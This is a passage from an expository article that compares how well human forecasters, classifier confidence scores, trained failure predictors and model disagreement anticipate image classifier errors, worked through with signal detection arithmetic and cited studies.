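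People who make repeated attempts are likely to find a failure even without insight. If a model fails on a quarter of questions, someone who asks five at random has a 76% chance of at least one failure, and someone who asks ten has a 94% chance. Workers also saw each answer before writing the next question, so they could keep trying variations on anything that had led the model to a wrong answer. In both studies, the success rates combine early and late attempts by many workers, so they don't show whether anyone improved with practice.

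Some of the weaknesses the question writers found were specific to the copy of the model they had used. That copy scored 10.3% on the final questions, while another copy trained from a different random starting point scored 26.6%. This was still far below the second copy's 71.4% on ordinary questions, so most of the final questions exposed weaknesses that both copies shared. People scored 91% on the final questions.

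Subject experts can also find model failures on questions that are not hard for people. In *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), trivia enthusiasts wrote text questions with a model's help. The questions reduced the accuracy of strong question-answering systems by up to a relative 40%, but people found them no harder than ordinary ones. Testing ideas on a model may therefore help experts stop assuming that what is easy for them is easy for the model.

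Android Police's *machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021) describes an image version of the game, a Google challenge that invited people to search a public collection for photographs that models confidently misclassify, using 24 target labels. Searchers would still find many failures in newer models, since the 24 models that Guo and colleagues analysed failed on about two thirds of their first attempts at the visual questions.

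Finding failures is easier than forecasting them because the searcher chooses the inputs. Someone who discovers that a model cannot read text in photographs can show it shop signs and make it fail nearly every time. If text causes 5% of the model's errors, a forecaster with the same knowledge can predict only 5% of them, because the forecaster has to judge whatever pictures the model is given.

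## What human predictions are worth when errors are rare

A good classifier labels most pictures correctly in ordinary use, but errors are much more common in experiments. ResNet-50 had mislabelled two thirds of the images that Yang and colleagues showed people, and every pair that Meding and colleagues used contained a failure. Researchers need many errors to measure how well people can pick them out, but people's warnings are far less reliable when errors are rare, even if their skill is the same.

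### How many warnings are right

Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 images, and a forecaster can tell failures from successes as well as Meding and colleagues' observers could (a d′ of 1.26). With a neutral criterion, the forecaster's detection rate is 73.6% and the false alarm rate is 26.4%:

errors caught = 0.736 × 50 ≈ 37

false alarms = 0.264 × 950 ≈ 251

Only 37 of the 288 warnings, about 13%, were right. If the classifier had misclassified half of the 1,000 images, 74% of the same forecaster's warnings would have been right.

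The forecaster can be stricter and warn only about the images that look most likely to fail. The last column of this table shows what happens if the classifier mislabels only 10 of the 1,000 images:

| Criterion c | Errors caught (of 50) | False alarms | Warnings that are right, 5% error rate | Warnings that are right, 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 251 | 13% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 23 | 80 | 22% | 5% |
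| 1.5 | 10 | 16 | 38% | 10% |
| 2.0 | 4 | 4 | 51% | 17% |

For half of the warnings to be right at a 5% error rate, the forecaster has to miss 46 of the 50 errors.

These figures are probably optimistic, because the d′ of 1.26 comes from the easiest and hardest photographs. With the d′ of 0.60 from Yang and colleagues' experiment, a neutral forecaster would catch 31 errors and raise 363 false alarms. About 8% of the warnings would be right, hardly better than the 5% from flagging images at random. The fifth experiment in *When will AI misclassify?* found that people can anticipate errors in a continuous stream of pictures, but most of their warnings would still be wrong if errors were this rare.

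### The classifier's own confidence

Using a classifier's confidence score to predict its errors takes almost no extra work. Researchers often measure how well this works with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen error. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* uses AUROC for an X-ray classifier and notes that 0.5 means a score contains no information about whether answers are correct.

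AUROC equals accuracy in choosing between two images, so the 81.4% accuracy of Meding and colleagues' observers corresponds to an AUROC of 0.814. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.865 and 0.878 for the confidence of two versions of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On 77 sets of altered or unusual images, the average AUROC was 0.854 for ViT-B/16 and 0.832 for EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network.

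Simple confidence is hard to improve on. On ViT-B/16, it did better than all 18 other existing scores that Shin and Kim tried. Their own method combines confidence with an image's distance, in the network's internal representation, from training images that the network correctly gave the same label. Adding this distance raised the average AUROC by only 0.001 for ViT-B/16 and 0.009 for EfficientNet-B4.

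Confidence can be much less reliable for vision-language models that answer in free text. Vo and colleagues tested four small ones on factual questions about things the models had recognised in pictures. They scored how well several measures picked out the correct answers, on a scale where guessing gave about 30 out of 100. The probability a model assigned to its own answer also scored 30, while a simple program that read the model's internal activity before it answered scored 63.

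### Models trained to predict failure

Researchers can also train a second model to predict a classifier's errors, using examples of its correct and incorrect answers. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) did this for CLIP, using CLIP's representations of the image, the label it chose and the other possible labels. On ImageNet, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.808 for CLIP's own confidence. For example, when CLIP labeled a mailbox a birdhouse, the predictor detected the error, but CLIP's confidence did not reveal it.

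Catching nearly all the errors still requires many false alarms. To catch 95% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet, the trained predictor has to flag 47.4% of the correct answers, compared with 71.3% when using CLIP's confidence. This advantage nearly disappeared when Lafon and colleagues trained the predictor on captioned web images and tested it on 12 other collections, where the false alarm rates averaged 68.6% for the predictor and 70.5% for CLIP's confidence. A trained predictor therefore seems to need examples of errors on the kind of image it will be used on.

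In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang (2024) built a predictor that is closer to a human forecaster because it uses only the image. They trained this "mentor" network on images with tiny changes designed to mislead ResNet-50, including some that ResNet-50 still classified correctly. They then tested it on ordinary, corrupted and deliberately altered images, and averaged its accuracy on the images ResNet-50 got wrong with its accuracy on those it got right. It scored 70.4%, compared with 65.1% for a fixed confidence threshold and 50% for guessing. By the same measure, Yang and colleagues' participants scored 58.9% without explanations, though on different images.

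The mentor did especially well on deliberately altered images, so its advantage over confidence may be smaller on ordinary photographs. Han and Zhang also found that mentors trained on one classifier's errors could usually predict another's about as well, as expected when classifiers share many errors.

The next table puts people and automatic predictors on one scale. The last column assumes that a reviewer can check only the 200 images ranked most likely to fail, out of 1,000 images with 50 errors. It converts each AUROC to a d′ and uses the bell curves of signal detection theory:

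| Forecast | AUROC | d′ | Errors among the 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.50 | 0 | 10 |
| People, Yang and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.60 | 20 |
| CLIP's confidence, ImageNet | 0.808 | 1.23 | 31 |
| People, Meding and colleagues | 0.814 | 1.26 | 32 |
| ViT-B/16's confidence, altered and unusual images | 0.854 | 1.49 | 35 |
| ViT-B/16's confidence, ImageNet | 0.878 | 1.65 | 38 |
| Lafon and colleagues' predictor for CLIP, ImageNet | 0.895 | 1.77 | 40 |

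The comparison favors Meding and colleagues' observers, because the automatic predictors had to rank every image in their test sets. People would probably predict errors less accurately than a good classifier's own confidence if both were tested on the same full range of images.

### Disagreement among models

Another automatic warning is to run several models on the same image and flag it if their answers differ. This can't reveal errors that all the models make in the same way. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* reports that every model tested misclassified the same 823 images of skin. If the errors had been spread over the images at random, between 0 and 3 images would have been misclassified by every model. The models may have disagreed on some of the 823, because they can be wrong in different ways. But agreement between models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be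 if their errors were independent.

A person's answer can be more useful than a second model's. Liu and colleagues replaced the low-confidence answers of 13 CIFAR-10 classifiers with labels from one human annotator. The annotators were less accurate overall than any of the classifiers, but their labels raised the classifiers' accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. Using the best available second classifier instead raised it by only 1.1 to 2.4 points. For one classifier that was right 85.0% of the time, a single annotator added 5.1 points and a majority vote of three added 8.2.

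People might add less to classifiers trained on labels with fewer mistakes. The annotators also gave their own labels rather than predicting the classifiers' errors, so the result shows that people have information the classifiers lack, but not that they can use it to predict failures.

### Adding a human forecast to confidence

No published experiment appears to have measured how much human forecasts add to a classifier's confidence. Signal detection theory gives an estimate. If a person's impressions and the classifier's confidence are unrelated except that both reflect whether the classifier is right, the best combination of the two has

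combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

ViT-B/16's confidence on ImageNet has a d′ of 1.65. Adding predictions from a person with a d′ of 0.60 would raise the combined d′ to 1.76. In the example with 50 errors, catching 37 of them would then cause about 124 false alarms instead of 146. Someone would have to look at all 1,000 images to avoid those 22 false alarms.

The benefit shrinks if the person tends to doubt the same images as the classifier. It disappears if the correlation between their doubts, measured separately among errors and among correct answers, reaches 0.36 (0.60 divided by 1.65). Some correlation is likely, because people and classifiers have trouble with many of the same images.

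Errors that a classifier makes with high confidence are even rarer than errors in general, so people may be less useful for catching them than they seem. ResNet-50 made such an error when it labelled a fox squirrel from ImageNet-A "sea lion" with 99% confidence. If a reviewer checked the 200 images with the lowest confidence in the example, the other 800 would contain only about 12 errors. A person with a d′ of 1.26 on those 800 images and a neutral criterion would catch about 9 of the errors and raise 208 false alarms, so only 4% of the warnings would be right.

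### Judging after the answer is visible

Warnings are far more reliable when a person can check the classifier's answer. Suppose a person labels 98% of the 1,000 images correctly and flags every image where the classifier disagrees. If the person's errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the person would catch at least 49 of the 50 errors and raise about 19 false alarms. More than 70% of the warnings would be right, compared with 13% for the forecaster.

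Checking works less well on images that people also find difficult, and these are often the ones a system sends them. A selective prediction system keeps the answers its model is confident about and sends uncertain images to people. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied such a system for camera traps, which photograph wildlife when something moves. The task was to say whether a picture contained an animal. The model gave each picture a score from 0 to 1, and the system sent people the pictures with scores in a middle range, which were about 1% of the total.

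The researchers showed 80 of these pictures to 198 people. The model had classified half of them correctly. For each picture, participants saw the model's prediction, a notice that the model had passed the picture on, both, or neither. Participants were right 61.9% of the time with only the notice and 58.4% with neither. The published averages imply about 59% with both and 56% with only the prediction. In earlier labelling of a much wider range of pictures, individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time.

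Seeing the model's prediction lowered people's accuracy when it was wrong more than it raised their accuracy when it was right. On pictures the model got wrong, people who saw its prediction without the notice scored 41.9%, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. Compared with seeing neither message, seeing only the prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on these pictures and raised it by 5.1 points on those the model got right. Bondi and colleagues explain that people already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so correct predictions had less room to improve accuracy. People were also more likely to follow the model when they felt unsure.

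Showing people the model's prediction might do less harm in ordinary use if the model were right about more than half of the pictures it passed to them. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern would hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise. Still, if people gave their own answer before seeing the model's, a wrong prediction could not influence that answer.

The study also gives some evidence that how hard people find a picture helps predict the model's errors beyond what its confidence already shows. When people did not see the model's prediction, they classified 66.3% of the pictures it got right correctly, and 50.5% of those it got wrong. If they had flagged every picture they got wrong, and no others, their d′ for detecting the model's errors would have been about 0.4. The effect is small, but all of these pictures had already been identified as doubtful from the model's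 confidence.

### Where foresight is good enough

People's predictions are useful for choosing test images, because a false alarm wastes only the time needed to test one image. With the strict criterion of 1.5 in the earlier example, a person would select about 26 images, and the classifier would get about 10 of them wrong. In a random selection of 26, it would get one or two wrong. People can also choose test images before developers have finished the classifier, when no confidence scores exist.

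A person's ranking can also help reviewers decide what to check first. By the estimates above, reviewing the first 200 images in a human ranking would find two to three times as many errors as reviewing 200 images at random. If the classifier's confidence scores are available, ranking by them will usually work better and take less effort. People's rankings are more useful when a service returns only a label, or when its confidence scores are unreliable.

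People can do even better by identifying kinds of images that are risky. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 mislabelled 24.7% of photographs with a mild change in brightness and 93.0% of those with heavy impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the picture. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 images in the earlier example had heavy impulse noise and the classifier failed on them at the same rate. Flagging all 20 would catch about 19 of the 50 errors with only one false alarm. The person would only need to recognise the noise and know that it often causes errors, without judging how hard each picture was.

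People can learn about such weaknesses from past errors. *Deep blueprint*, a guide to image classification for ecologists, recommends that a subject expert look at misclassified images grouped by correct label and wrong answer. The expert can look for features that may have caused the confusion, such as poor image quality or natural variation within a species. Once people have found a dangerous condition, software may be able to detect it in new images, so nobody has to watch for it.

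People do not predict errors well enough to veto individual decisions in a fast stream. In the original example, the neutral forecaster would block about seven correct answers for every error caught, and still let 13 of the 50 errors through. At a 1% error rate, it would block about 36 correct answers per error caught. That could be worthwhile if errors were extremely harmful and a second check took little effort, but the forecaster would also have to judge each picture before the classifier acted on it. The example takes its d′ from Meding and colleagues' observers, who had as much time as they wanted.
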